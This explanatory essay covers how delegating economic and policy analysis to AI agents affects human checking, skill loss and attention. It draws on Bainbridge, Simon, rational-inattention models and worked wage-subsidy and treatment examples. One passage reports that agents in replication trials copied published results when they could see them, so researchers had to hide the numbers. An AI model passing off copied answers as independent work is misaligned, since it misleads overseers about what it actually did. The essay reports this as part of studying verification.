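# How delegating analysis to AI models changes human checking, dependence and false precision

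## What it means to delegate analysis and to check it

In delegated analysis, an AI model produces an estimate, an argument or a recommendation, and a person decides whether to use it. People have long handed analysis to assistants, consultants and statistical software, and answered for the decisions based on it. AI models let people hand over more, since a single request can now cover the search for evidence, the choice of a method, the arithmetic and the written conclusion. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the AI executes the task and a human remains responsible for it.

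The person responsible for a delegated analysis needs some way of knowing whether the output is good enough to act on. Checking, or verification, is any effort to find out whether an output is correct and fit for its use before relying on it. Delegation can weaken checking, because people may stop doing it or lose the skill. It can also create dependence, meaning that a person or organisation would perform much worse if the AI failed. The output can also have false precision, meaning that it looks more exact than the evidence and method allow.

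By late 2026 AI models can do much of the routine work of an economic analyst. Agents are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and a programming language. They can download data, choose research designs and statistical methods, produce tables and interpret the results, according to *Evaluating the Econometric Estimations of AI Agents*, a seminar notice from the International Health Economics Association. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on the published data and code of 4,452 economics articles, and the workflow developed a new extension of the analysis for 923 of them. Jason Furman, once the top White House economist, would now choose AI systems over 20 staff with current or future doctorates if he were running the Council of Economic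 Advisers, Irwin (2026) reports in *AI economic research is getting really good*. Furman also calls the factual output "completely reliable" when fact-checking agents go over it. Checks of whole papers have been less favorable. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, describes a University of Zurich project in which economic policy papers written by agents compete against papers written by humans. When two researchers ran an AI verifier on 1,000 of the project's papers, it found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842, according to a passage from The Economist that Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. A separate review of 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals found a grave error in one in ten, though The Economist cautions against comparing the two figures directly. A paper can have every fact right and still rest on a bad research design,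 so the Zurich result doesn't necessarily contradict Furman's remark.

### The steps of an analysis

An analyst frames a question, gathers evidence, chooses a method, calculates and interprets the result. The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's guidance on analytical quality, describes a similar sequence of scoping, design, analysis and delivery, and warns that stages often repeat or happen out of order.

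In an invented example, an official is considering a wage subsidy that would pay employers €500 a month, for one year, for each long-term unemployed person they hire. The budget is €120 million, enough for 20,000 hires. The official asks an AI agent how many jobs the subsidy would create. The agent reads evaluations of earlier schemes, downloads employment records, writes code and answers that the subsidy would create 7,640 jobs, at a cost of about €15,700 each.

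| Step | What someone has to settle in the wage-subsidy case |
|---|---|
| Framing the question | Whether "jobs created" means all subsidised hires, only those that employers would not have made anyway, or the second number minus jobs lost at competing firms |
| Gathering evidence | Which earlier schemes resemble this one, and which employment records to use |
| Choosing a method | Whether to compare subsidised firms with similar firms outside the scheme or with their own hiring a year before |
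| Calculating | 38.2% of 20,000 hires would not have happened otherwise, which gives 7,640 |
| Interpreting | Whether €15,700 a job is good value, and whether the jobs outlast the subsidy |

The official handed over all five steps, but could have kept some of them. Calculation is the easiest to split off. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data and a description of the method from 48 social-science papers and had them write the code from scratch. The three best agents matched the sign of the published coefficients (whether an effect was positive or negative) about 85–91% of the time. Afonso and Galiani delegated evidence gathering, using an AI tool to update a database of tax expenditures for eight Latin American and Caribbean countries. People specified the variables and the rules for sources, and the tool produced 136 evidence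 records from 129 sources for about the price of a few hours of a research assistant's time. The choice of method can also be delegated. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, finds that agents make searching through possible specifications fast and cheap, but also create more room for unreported choices.

Framing the question was the last part of analysis that people delegated. Earlier research agents worked within a field or towards a goal that a scientist had set. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that receives only a one- or two-sentence description of a broad area, then writes candidate questions and picks one.

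Framing can affect the answer more than any later step. In the wage-subsidy case, the answer is 20,000 jobs if every subsidised hire counts and 7,640 if only the additional ones do. It falls to 6,112 if one in five of those additional jobs displaces a job at a competing firm. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases. An official who does the sums by hand but lets the agent decide what "create" means has delegated more of the decision than one who defines "create" and lets the agent do the sums.

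### The parties

Under the British guidance, a commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst carries it out, an assurer reviews it independently, and an approver confirms that the review was adequate. In delegated analysis, the AI does the analyst's work. The commissioner sets the question, the reviewer checks the answer, and the decision-maker, who may be a minister much more senior than both, acts on it.

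One person may fill several roles in a small project, but the Government Analysis Function always requires the analyst and the assurer to be separate. An official working alone with an AI agent commissions the analysis, reviews it and makes the decision. This formally meets the rule, because the agent did the analysis. But a reviewer who wrote the request has already accepted its framing, and will find it hard to notice that the question was wrong.

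The guidance also distinguishes "verification", which tests whether an analysis meets its specification, from "validation", which tests whether it suits its purpose. Checking, as defined above, covers both. The figure of 7,640 could meet the official's specification and still mislead a minister who wanted to know about total employment.

### Four kinds of check

The quickest check is to ask whether the result looks plausible. The budget pays for 20,000 hires, so a reader who saw 76,400 would suspect a misplaced decimal. This check takes a minute and catches impossible values and wrong signs. It cannot show whether 7,640 or 4,200 is correct, because both look reasonable, and it can lead a reader to reject a true result because it is surprising.

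A reviewer can also read the reasoning and ask whether each step follows. This exposes contradictions, unsupported claims and methods that do not fit the question, but it is much less effective at revealing what the author left out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He tested only machines and did not count false alarms, so the percentages are weak evidence about human readers. Omissions are hard for any reviewer to catch, though. If the agent's report never mentions jobs lost at competing firms, every sentence in it may be true, and only a reader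 who already expects the report to cover those losses will notice that they are absent.

An independent recalculation goes back to the data. Kohler and colleagues distinguish between rerunning the original code, writing new code from the description of the method, and trying other reasonable methods on the same data. Rerunning the code shows whether it produces the reported figures, but it also reproduces any mistakes in the code. Writing new code reveals differences between the method the analyst described and the one they used. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) notes that just trying to carry out a described method can make its ambiguities explicit. Trying other methods shows how much the answer depends on the one the analyst chose.

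When Schwartz and colleagues ran their recalculation workflow on 4,452 packages, it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Some of these discrepancies may be trivial, so the count doesn't show how many conclusions fail. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the paper or the recalculation was wrong. Kohler and colleagues traced most of the mismatches they found to papers that described their methods incompletely, and a smaller part to agents that misread or ignored the description.

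The recalculation also has to be actually independent. In early trials, agents often copied the published results when they could see them, so Kohler and colleagues had to hide the numbers. If a second agent has seen "7,640" in the official's request, its recalculation is a poor test of that figure. Even a blind recalculation uses the same question and data, so if the employment records leave out small firms, both answers will be off in the same direction.

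Later outcomes can reveal errors that everyone shared beforehand, but they take time to arrive and, for a question like the official's, are hard to interpret. After two years, the ministry can count 20,000 subsidised hires, but it can't tell from that count whether 7,640 of them were additional, because nobody observes what employers would have done without the money. It would need a comparison, perhaps with regions that joined the scheme later, and that new analysis would have errors of its own. Outcomes are a much better check when a question recurs. For example, a shop can compare its weekly sales forecast with actual sales about fifty times a year.

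### Why checking can be easy or hard

Some answers are much quicker to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes a search, but multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm them takes seconds. Citations are often similar, since finding the right study may take a day and opening it to check for the quoted figure takes minutes. Formal proofs are the extreme case, because a computer can check every step. An estimate such as 7,640 has no such quick test. A reviewer cannot tell from the number alone whether it is right, and must redo much of the analysis to be confident in it.

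Checking also usually takes less effort when the reviewer already suspects a particular flaw, because they can test one step instead of the whole paper. The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several AI models to check four published theory papers, each with an error that he had helped to identify or correct. His abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), reports that the best model sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. This result is consistent with the difference in effort, though four papers are a small sample and Toda warns that some of the material may have been in the models' training data.

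Checking therefore takes more effort as it becomes more thorough. Huang and colleagues assume that early effort catches obvious errors, and that later effort goes into recomputing results, comparing them with outside sources or consulting an expert.

### Willingness, ability and opportunity

Whether a person does these checks well depends on willingness, ability and opportunity. Willingness is how much effort the person chooses to spend. Ability is skill at detecting a given kind of error, measured without the AI's help unless stated otherwise. Opportunity is having the time, materials and access that a check requires.

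Huang and colleagues use a formula that separates effort from skill. In one common version, the probability that a reviewer detects an AI error is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is effort on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is the reviewer's reliability at verification. A reviewer with α = 3 who makes half the possible effort has a 78% chance of detecting an error, compared with 63% for a reviewer with α = 1 who makes full effort. With no effort, the chance is zero at any level of skill.

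Checking takes motive, skill, and access to the data and code, and any one of these can be missing when the other two are present. A ministry economist with the skill and time may skip the check because she would do the work, while most of the loss from a bad subsidy would fall on others. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker and the institution put different values on success, failure and effort, so a rational worker can check less than the institution would like. An official may want to check and have all the code, but not know that comparing firms' hiring with their own hiring a year earlier would credit the subsidy with hiring caused by an economic recovery. Or the economist may have the skill and want to check, but have only the agent's one-page answer, without the data or code. Missing materials can also prevent checks of published research. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026)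 describes an automated workflow that reproduced 87% of 92 studies from start to finish, and incomplete replication materials caused the failures.

Checking can fail for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. A training course, for example, will not help an economist who never receives the code. An organisation chart will not reveal the problem. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, argue that the presence of reviewers in a process does not establish that they can still recognise the relevant errors. They distinguish between an expert who has lost touch with the current situation, a reviewer who defers to the automated aid, and a reviewer whose competence has declined.

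### The ironies of automation

People lose skills they do not practise, and automation reduces their practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge focused on this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers had automated normal running in these settings and left human operators to watch the system and take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not automate. These include the abnormal cases, which require more skill than average.

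Yet the operator now has fewer chances to build that skill. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and that they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without practice is not enough. The first people to supervise an automated plant are usually its former manual operators, who bring their skills with them, but their successors never had that practice. A plant can therefore run safely for years on skills that new operators are no longer learning. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

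Bainbridge also called supervising a computer's decisions "an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is deciding well. The operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable in general.

Not all of Bainbridge's argument applies to analysis. Her operators sometimes had seconds to act, and they had to watch displays on which almost nothing happened, which people cannot do attentively for more than about half an hour. Someone reviewing a report has neither problem, and Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. But her point about practice does apply. An economist who has built a dozen subsidy estimates by hand has probably forgotten to subtract displaced jobs at least once, and has looked for them ever since. If agents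 produce every routine estimate, a newcomer may never make that mistake or learn to look for it, and will be the reviewer when an unusual scheme arrives. Bainbridge did not measure how much skill people lose this way, or how fast. Evidence on that came later, from medicine, aviation and other fields.

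## Bounded rationality and what AI changes about it

Even a reviewer who keeps the skills Bainbridge worried operators would lose has limited time and can follow only a limited number of lines of reasoning at once. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) built a theory of choice around limits like these. The theory became known as bounded rationality, a phrase that Competition Policy International, an antitrust publisher, traces to a book Simon published in 1957.

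### Good enough instead of best

Simon argued against "economic man", the decision-maker of traditional economic theory. Economic man knows his options and what would follow from each, or at least the probabilities. He can rank every outcome and calculate which option gives the best result. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted to replace economic man with a chooser of limited knowledge and computing power, who simplifies a problem in order to solve it.

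The 1955 paper cites Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) for the point that most questions about the internal structure of a firm or agency would disappear if people had the full rationality of economic man. People delegate analysis because they lack that rationality. A minister who already knew every evaluation of every wage subsidy, and could work out what each one implied, would have little need for analysts, summaries or reviewers.

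Simon illustrates a simpler way to choose with the sale of a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. To calculate the best minimum price for each day, the seller would need to know the probability of every possible offer on all later days. Sellers rarely know that, but they can settle on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and take the first offer above it. Psychologists call such a threshold an aspiration level, and stopping the search at the first option that passes it is called satisficing. Simon suggested that the threshold rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they don't, and that people who keep failing may also look for options they had not considered.

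Simon made the same point about chess. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal sequences. In two positions that he tried himself, Simon cut this to fewer than 100 lines of play by looking for a good move instead of the best one. The size of that reduction is hard to dispute, but two chess positions and common experience are weak evidence for a theory of human choice, and Simon admitted that he was relying on "casual empiricism".

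Satisficing only works if people can recognise a good-enough option. A house seller can, because $16,000 is visibly more than $15,000, and a chess player only has to notice when a position is clearly won. The official in the wage-subsidy case cannot tell from the figure 7,640 itself whether it is good enough, and may instead judge what is visible, such as a plausible size, a named method and a tidy table. An AI agent can usually supply all of these on the first attempt, so the search stops there. On Simon's account, easy success should raise the official's standards. That would help if the official began asking for a second method or for evidence on displaced jobs, but not if the official only asked for better charts.

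### The cost of receiving information

In a 1971 essay on the design of organisations, Simon turned from computation to attention. He wrote that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). He added that the recipient bears most of the cost of information, and suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

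Checking delegated analysis can cost far more than generating it. Suppose an AI agent produces an estimate for €5, and an economist paid €60 an hour takes three hours to check it. The estimate then costs €185, of which €180 pays for the economist's time. A decision-maker who looks only at the price of the AI will order too much analysis.

Simon thought information systems could ease the problem under a condition that *Information and Attention* quotes from the essay. A computer or a new department reduces the load on the rest of an organisation only if it puts out less information than it saves others from receiving. It can do this by storing information until somebody needs it, or by filtering it into something that takes less time to read. An agent that turns forty evaluations of wage subsidies into one accurate page easily meets this condition, while one that turns a one-line request into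 a forty-page report probably does not.

He also passed on a rule from his father, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." Some people talk faster than a listener can think, and the listener finds the hole in the argument only the next day, so the rule gives the listener time to find it before signing. AI models can write a well-argued case for almost anything faster than a person can read it, so the rule seems to apply to them too.

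### Whether the limit has moved

Simon's two themes, limited computation and scarce attention, lead to an argument about AI:

1. Limits on computation and attention constrain human judgement.
2. AI makes computation cheap.
3. Evaluating an AI's output still takes human attention.
4. AI outputs multiply faster than human attention does.
5. So the limit that binds moves from producing analysis to evaluating it.

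Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, similarly concludes that when analysis takes less effort, it can become more important to decide what deserves attention and to check whether the analysis addresses the right problem. He calls this an inference from Simon's work, not a finding Simon reported.

The safest of the five claims is that judgement has limits. The claim about easier computation is also largely right, as long as it covers only computation. Schwartz and colleagues could rework thousands of articles, which no team of people would have attempted. But Simon listed limits on knowledge as well as calculation, and AI relaxes these unevenly. An agent can find and read studies that the official did not know about, but it cannot look up how many subsidised workers their employers would have hired anyway. Hill notes that specifying the objective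 and evaluating the evidence can also remain constraints after AI has removed others.

Evaluating an output can take seconds or almost as long as the original analysis, and the total effort also depends on the number of outputs. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models a shopper who receives several suggestions from an AI assistant, and assumes that the effort of evaluating them grows with the logarithm of their number. Going from one suggestion to two then adds as much effort as going from eight to sixteen. That may suit headphones, which a shopper can compare at a glance. It is too optimistic for policy estimates that each need a separate recalculation, where sixteen estimates would take about sixteen times as long as one. The model also includes the shopper's effort in explaining what they want. Delegation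 takes attention before any output exists, just as the official has to work out what "jobs created" should mean.

Whether AI produces more than people can attend to depends on how they use it. An agent can limit its output. In the shopping model, the assistant considers the shopper's effort when choosing how many suggestions to make, and in one example it stops at 15. But people are tempted to ask for more when prices are low. Suppose the official would have needed 80 hours to read forty evaluations, but can read the agent's one-page summary in ten minutes. If the official then asks for thirty variants of the estimate and spends ten minutes reading and three hours checking each one, the work takes 95 hours, or five without the checks.

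Condensing an analysis can also hide caveats that the reader needs. Hill uses the term "qualification attrition" for the way assumptions, uncertainties and dissent can drop out as an analysis passes from analyst to AI summary to briefing, even when everyone involved does competent work. A one-page summary can still keep the important caveats, which can also get buried in a long report. But when they are missing, the reader has to either spend the time saved by the summary recovering them or decide without them.

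This example shows when the conclusion follows. A team has 440 hours of staff time a week, and each estimate takes 40 hours to produce by hand and four to evaluate. The team can finish ten estimates a week and spends 9% of its time on evaluation. If an AI agent cuts the staff time for producing an estimate to one hour, the team can finish 88 a week and spends 80% of its time on evaluation. The main limit on output has then shifted from production to evaluation, consistent with the argument. Eliminating the remaining production time would raise output only to 110 estimates a week, whereas halving evaluation time would raise it to about 147.

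The ministry may still want only ten estimates, however, rather than 88. Producing them would take ten hours and leave 430, or 43 hours to evaluate each one. The team could recalculate every estimate from scratch and try a second method, which it never had time to do before. Faster analysis therefore makes attention scarcer only if the organisation orders more analysis or cuts its staff. Many organisations will do one or the other, because that is how they would benefit from the faster analysis, but bounded rationality alone does not imply that they will.

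### Ecological rationality and the case for deferring

A different objection is that people don't need to evaluate each output. It draws on ecological rationality, whose best-known advocate is the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. On this view, a way of deciding is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it. According to the summary of this work in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, 2026), people deal with uncertainty by using simple rules that ignore part of the information. One rule is to count the reasons for and against an option without weighting them. Another is to ask a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and act on the first decisive answer.

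Gigerenzer claims that these simple rules save effort and can also be more accurate than complicated methods when nobody knows all the possible outcomes or their probabilities. A complicated method with many adjustable parts tends to fit chance patterns in past data and do badly on new cases. On this view, someone who collects and weighs all the available information may decide more slowly and make a worse decision.

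"Accept what a reliable source says" is a rule of the same kind. People follow it with pharmacists, maps and pocket calculators. Someone who has accepted a calculator's answers for thirty years without checking any has not been careless. If an AI model is more reliable at a task than the person using it, accepting its answers may give better results than evaluating each one, because the person will sometimes overrule a correct answer. Scarce attention would then matter much less, since using the model well would require little of it.

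This objection defeats the strong version of the argument, in which every output needs its own evaluation. Some evaluation is still needed, because under ecological rationality, how well a rule works depends on the environment. Deferring works where the source is reliable, so somebody has to find out where it is reliable.

Suppose an office receives 200 AI estimates a year, and a proper check takes three hours. Checking them all would take 600 hours, while checking 60 at random would take 180. If all 60 are correct, the office can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below 5%, which gives it good grounds to defer on routine estimates. But if one estimate in ten concerns an unusual kind of scheme, the sample will include only about six of those. Even if all six are correct, the error rate on unusual schemes could be as high as 39%, at the same level of confidence. The office therefore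 has very weak grounds to defer on unusual schemes, where mistakes are perhaps most likely.

A record of a model's reliability also goes out of date when the supplier replaces the model, and it is hard to build one when people can't learn the right answer from outcomes, as with the wage subsidy. Deferring to a model therefore takes far less attention, but people still have to judge how reliable it is on each kind of task, instead of judging each answer.

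### Rational inattention

In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that respected economists, including Milton Friedman, had tried to exclude the study of how people actually decide from economics. Economists have since built limited attention into their models. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2023) reviews a family of models that combine human limits with the usual assumption that people choose as well as they can. In these models, people can't digest all the available information, so they choose what to focus on and stop when learning more would take more attention than it is worth.

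In these models, a person chooses how to investigate so as to maximise

*expected payoff of the decision − λ × (uncertainty before investigating − expected uncertainty afterwards).*

The number λ is the penalty per unit of attention. Shannon entropy, −Σ p ln p, is a common measure of uncertainty, where p is the probability of each possible state of the world and the sum covers all states. Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and about 0.69 for someone who thinks only two states are possible and both are equally likely.

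In an invented example, an official has to approve or reject a scheme that is equally likely to be good or bad. A correct decision is worth €10,000, a wrong one is worth nothing, and λ, the price of attention, is €5,000. The best plan is to investigate until the official is 88% sure either way. The decision is then worth €8,808 on average, or €7,169 after subtracting the €1,639 that the investigation costs in attention. If λ doubles because the official is busier, the best plan is to stop at 73%, and the decision is worth €7,311 on average before subtracting the cost of attention.

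Decision quality, which economists call gross utility, is the expected payoff of the final decision, here €8,808 or €7,311. Net utility is that payoff minus the cost of attention. Something that saves the official effort can therefore raise net utility while lowering decision quality.

Simon would probably have objected to the whole approach. His decision-makers generally don't know how much effort more information would take or how to weigh that effort against other things, so they cannot work out the best amount to gather. The official in the example knows all of this exactly. Rational inattention is better read as a benchmark for what people with limited attention would do if they managed it perfectly. In such a model, any harm from AI advice is not due to carelessness or misplaced trust.

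### Two possible states

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) uses rational inattention to study a person who receives a machine's prediction before deciding. The prediction is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and taking it in requires no effort. The person can then investigate further. In the paper's simple setting of two possible states and two possible actions, the machine always improves the overall accuracy of decisions.

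The official's scheme, which is either good or bad, shows why. Without AI, the official investigates until 88% sure. If an AI model's advice moves the official from 50% to 70% sure that the scheme is good, investigating until 88% sure is still worthwhile. The investigation now costs €1,228 instead of €1,639, and the decision is as good as before. If the advice moves the official to 95%, no investigation is worth its cost, but the decision is better than one made at 88%. The official skips the investigation only when the advice has already made them surer than the investigation would have.

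Boyacı and colleagues add two qualifications. Overall accuracy can rise while one type of error becomes more common. For instance, if false negatives fall from 8 to 2 in every hundred cases while false positives rise from 4 to 6, total errors fall from 12 to 8, but the change is worse for anyone whom a false positive harms. The machine can also lead people to work harder when they have the least attention to spare. A busy official who thinks a scheme is 95% likely to be bad would reject it unread, but advice that lowers this to 60% would make it worth reading.

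Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) proved in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that in any problem with two possible states, AI advice never lowers decision quality, averaged over the AI's possible outputs. This holds for any number of actions, any payoffs and a broad class of attention costs that includes the entropy formula. With two states, a belief is a single probability, which advice can only raise or lower. With more states, advice can also change which question seems worth investigating.

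### Three possible states

Chen and colleagues then show that three states are enough for advice to do harm. In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. With probability 0.3, the patient is at low risk and treatment helps a little, giving a utility of 1. With probability 0.6, the treatment is wrong for the patient and does harm, giving a utility of −3. With probability 0.1, the patient is severely ill and treatment gives a utility of 3. Not treating always gives a utility of 0, and λ is 1.

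Treating everyone would yield 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 3, or −1.2 on average, so a doctor with no further information should treat nobody. Investigating first is better, though even the best investigation is imperfect. It leads the doctor to treat 44% of low-risk patients, 86% of severe ones and just over 1% of those whom the treatment would harm. Decision quality is then 0.364 per patient, and subtracting 0.244 for the investigation leaves 0.120.

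Now suppose an AI model identifies, without error, which patients are severely ill. The doctor treats the one in ten who are. For each of the others, the doctor now knows that the chance of low risk is one in three and the chance of harm is two in three. Treating them all without investigating would give an average payoff of −1.67. A perfect investigation would gain only 0.33 per patient, by finding the low-risk third, while the investigation itself would subtract 0.64. Chen and colleagues show that no partial investigation would gain more than it subtracts either, so the doctor stops investigating and treats none of these patients.

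| For every 1,000 patients | Payoff from treating one | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at low risk | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| 600 whom treatment would harm | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 severely ill | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| **Decision quality (total payoff)** | | **364** | **300** |
| Cost of investigating | | 244 | 0 |
| Net utility | | 120 | 300 |

With the advice, 14 more severely ill patients get treatment and nine patients avoid harm. But 133 low-risk patients miss a treatment that would have helped them, which outweighs the gains and lowers decision quality by 17.6%. Without the advice, a single investigation could find both the severely ill and the low-risk patients. Once the AI does the more valuable part of that job, the rest is no longer worth the doctor's effort.

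The advice more than doubles net utility, so it is a clear improvement if the doctor's effort counts as much as the patients' health. The doctor has not made a mistake, or shown what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Chen and colleagues use decision quality, which leaves out the saved effort, because effort is often private and hard for others to observe. The loss in decision quality therefore matters most when one person does the investigating and another lives with the decision, as with doctors and patients, or officials and the unemployed. Whether effort is included also affects what counts as overreliance. Judged by the patients' results alone, the doctor should have kept investigating after the AI's answer, but stopping was right if effort is included.

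To detect the problem, a hospital would have to look at whether doctors order fewer follow-up tests once they have the AI's advice, and at what happens to the patients whom those tests used to find. Testing the AI's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the AI in this example is never wrong. Chen and colleagues recommend recording this kind of follow-up work wherever people use AI advice.

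More informative AI advice can lower decision quality before raising it. In the treatment example, decision quality is 0.364 with no AI and 0.300 with an AI that identifies only the severely ill. An AI that identified all three groups would raise it to 0.600. Advice does harm when it discourages people from investigating but doesn't make up for what they would have found. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice is harmful, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative that first lowers decision quality and then raises it. They also show that making advice easier to interpret can lower decision quality, because people investigate less when advice is easier to absorb.

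These results show that the effect can occur, but not how often. Chen and colleagues chose the payoffs to produce it, although small changes to the numbers would not remove it. The doctor also knows exactly how reliable the AI is, which real users rarely do. Still, few delegated analyses have only two possible answers. A wage subsidy might create many jobs, create a few, or destroy more jobs at competing firms than it creates. An agent that reliably ruled out the first possibility could leave an official with too little reason to find out which of the other two is true.

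### Attention dilution

In the treatment example, the investigation stops. Chen and colleagues describe another kind of harm, "attention dilution", in which the investigation continues but shifts towards something less important. In their example, a person has to sort cases into four categories, three serious and one routine. A correct answer is worth 30 in a serious category and 5 in the routine one. The probability is 62% for the routine category and about 13% for each serious one. Attention takes great effort, with λ at 100. Without AI, the person never answers "routine", because even a blind guess at one serious category is worth more on average, and uses all available attention to tell the serious categories apart.

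The AI's advice then raises the probability of "routine" to 70% in four cases out of five, and lowers it to 30% in the fifth. At 70%, "routine" becomes an answer worth giving, and the person gives it 85% of the time. The person attends less to the distinctions among the serious categories. Decision quality falls from 4.594 to 4.567, or about 0.6%, while net utility rises.

This loss is much smaller than the one in the treatment example, and it occurs only under narrower conditions. With entropy costs, advice cannot lower decision quality in this kind of sorting problem if all the categories matter equally or if there are only three. The risk arises when one answer is common and low-stakes while several others are rare and serious, as in medical triage or any review queue where most items are fine.

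## When checking is worth its cost

In a queue where most items are fine, a reviewer has to decide which ones to check at all. A simple rule is to check when

*(chance of an error) × (chance of catching it) × (loss avoided by catching it) > cost of checking.*

Suppose a check catches 60% of errors, and catching an error avoids a loss of €1,000. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the check is worth 0.10 × 0.60 × €1,000, or €60 on average. At 99% accuracy it is worth €6. A check that costs €20 is therefore worth doing at 90% accuracy but not at 99%. Factories use a similar rule to decide whether to inspect incoming parts.

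Checking often saves less than one would expect from the size of the error, because fixing the error also costs money and some errors don't affect the decision. An official who would approve a wage subsidy for any estimate above 5,000 jobs gains little from learning that an estimate of 7,640 should have been 7,200.

When several checks are possible, the reviewer should compare each with the next cheaper one. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a model of AI agents that pass work to one another, derives this version of the rule. A more thorough check is worthwhile only if its extra cost is less than the loss from an error, times the chance of an error, times the extra share of errors it catches. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an error that would cost €5,000. Reading the reasoning costs €20 and catches half of all errors, so it is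 worth €250. A recalculation costs €180 and catches 80%, so it is worth €400. The recalculation costs €160 more than reading but is worth only €150 more, so the reviewer should just read the reasoning.

The effort of checking also limits what delegation can save. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using even if people review everything, provided that checking takes much less effort than producing the work. This is true of extracting fields from documents, but not of work that consists mostly of judgement. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the limit for GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. If experts review every attempt, even a perfect AI that answered instantly could make the work only 3.7 times faster.

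### Better AI and uncaught errors

The €20 check stops being worthwhile once the AI's error rate falls below 3.3%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs if the reviewer follows the rule.

| AI accuracy | Errors | Worth checking? | Caught | Uncaught | Checking cost plus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Yes | 60 | 40 | €60,000 |
| 96% | 40 | Yes | 24 | 16 | €36,000 |
| 97% | 30 | No | 0 | 30 | €30,000 |
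| 99% | 10 | No | 0 | 10 | €10,000 |

When accuracy rises from 96% to 97%, the reviewer stops checking and the number of uncaught errors almost doubles. Stopping is still the right decision because the total cost falls. But the €20,000 saved goes to whoever paid for the checks, who may not be the person who bears the €14,000 cost of the 14 additional uncaught errors.

The sudden rise comes from having only one check, which the reviewer either does or skips. In Lijo's model, the reviewer can search a draft for any length of time. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it, c the time it costs if nobody finds it, and q the share of drafts with an error. The best search time is

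*κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R),*

and the reviewer should not check at all if q is below q†. Lijo sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, which makes q† about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts have an error, the reviewer should search each one for about 12 minutes. If 1% do, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, so the better AI saves time without improving the final work. The final work improves only once the AI's error rate is below 0.85% and checking has stopped. The exact result depends on how quickly errors turn up during a search, and Lijo finds that the share of uncaught errors drifts under other assumptions.

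A reviewer who can tell which outputs are risky does much better. Suppose the AI is 99% accurate overall, but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the tasks. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so each check there is worth €60 instead of €6. For every 1,000 outputs, checking only that tenth costs €2,000 and catches six of the ten errors. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, similarly advises organisations to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others.

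### Separate payoffs for the worker and the institution

In the model of Huang and colleagues, which gives the worker and the institution different payoffs, the worker chooses d, the probability of delegating a task to the AI, and s, the effort spent verifying the output. The worker succeeds with probability p_w when doing the task by hand, and the AI succeeds with probability p_a. The function φ(s) gives the chance of detecting an AI error. After detecting one, the worker redoes the task by hand. The overall chance of success is

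*P = (1 − d) p_w + d [p_a + (1 − p_a) φ(s) p_w].*

If the AI itself is free to use, the expected cost of the worker's effort is

*C = (1 − d) C_w + d [C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) φ(s) C_w],*

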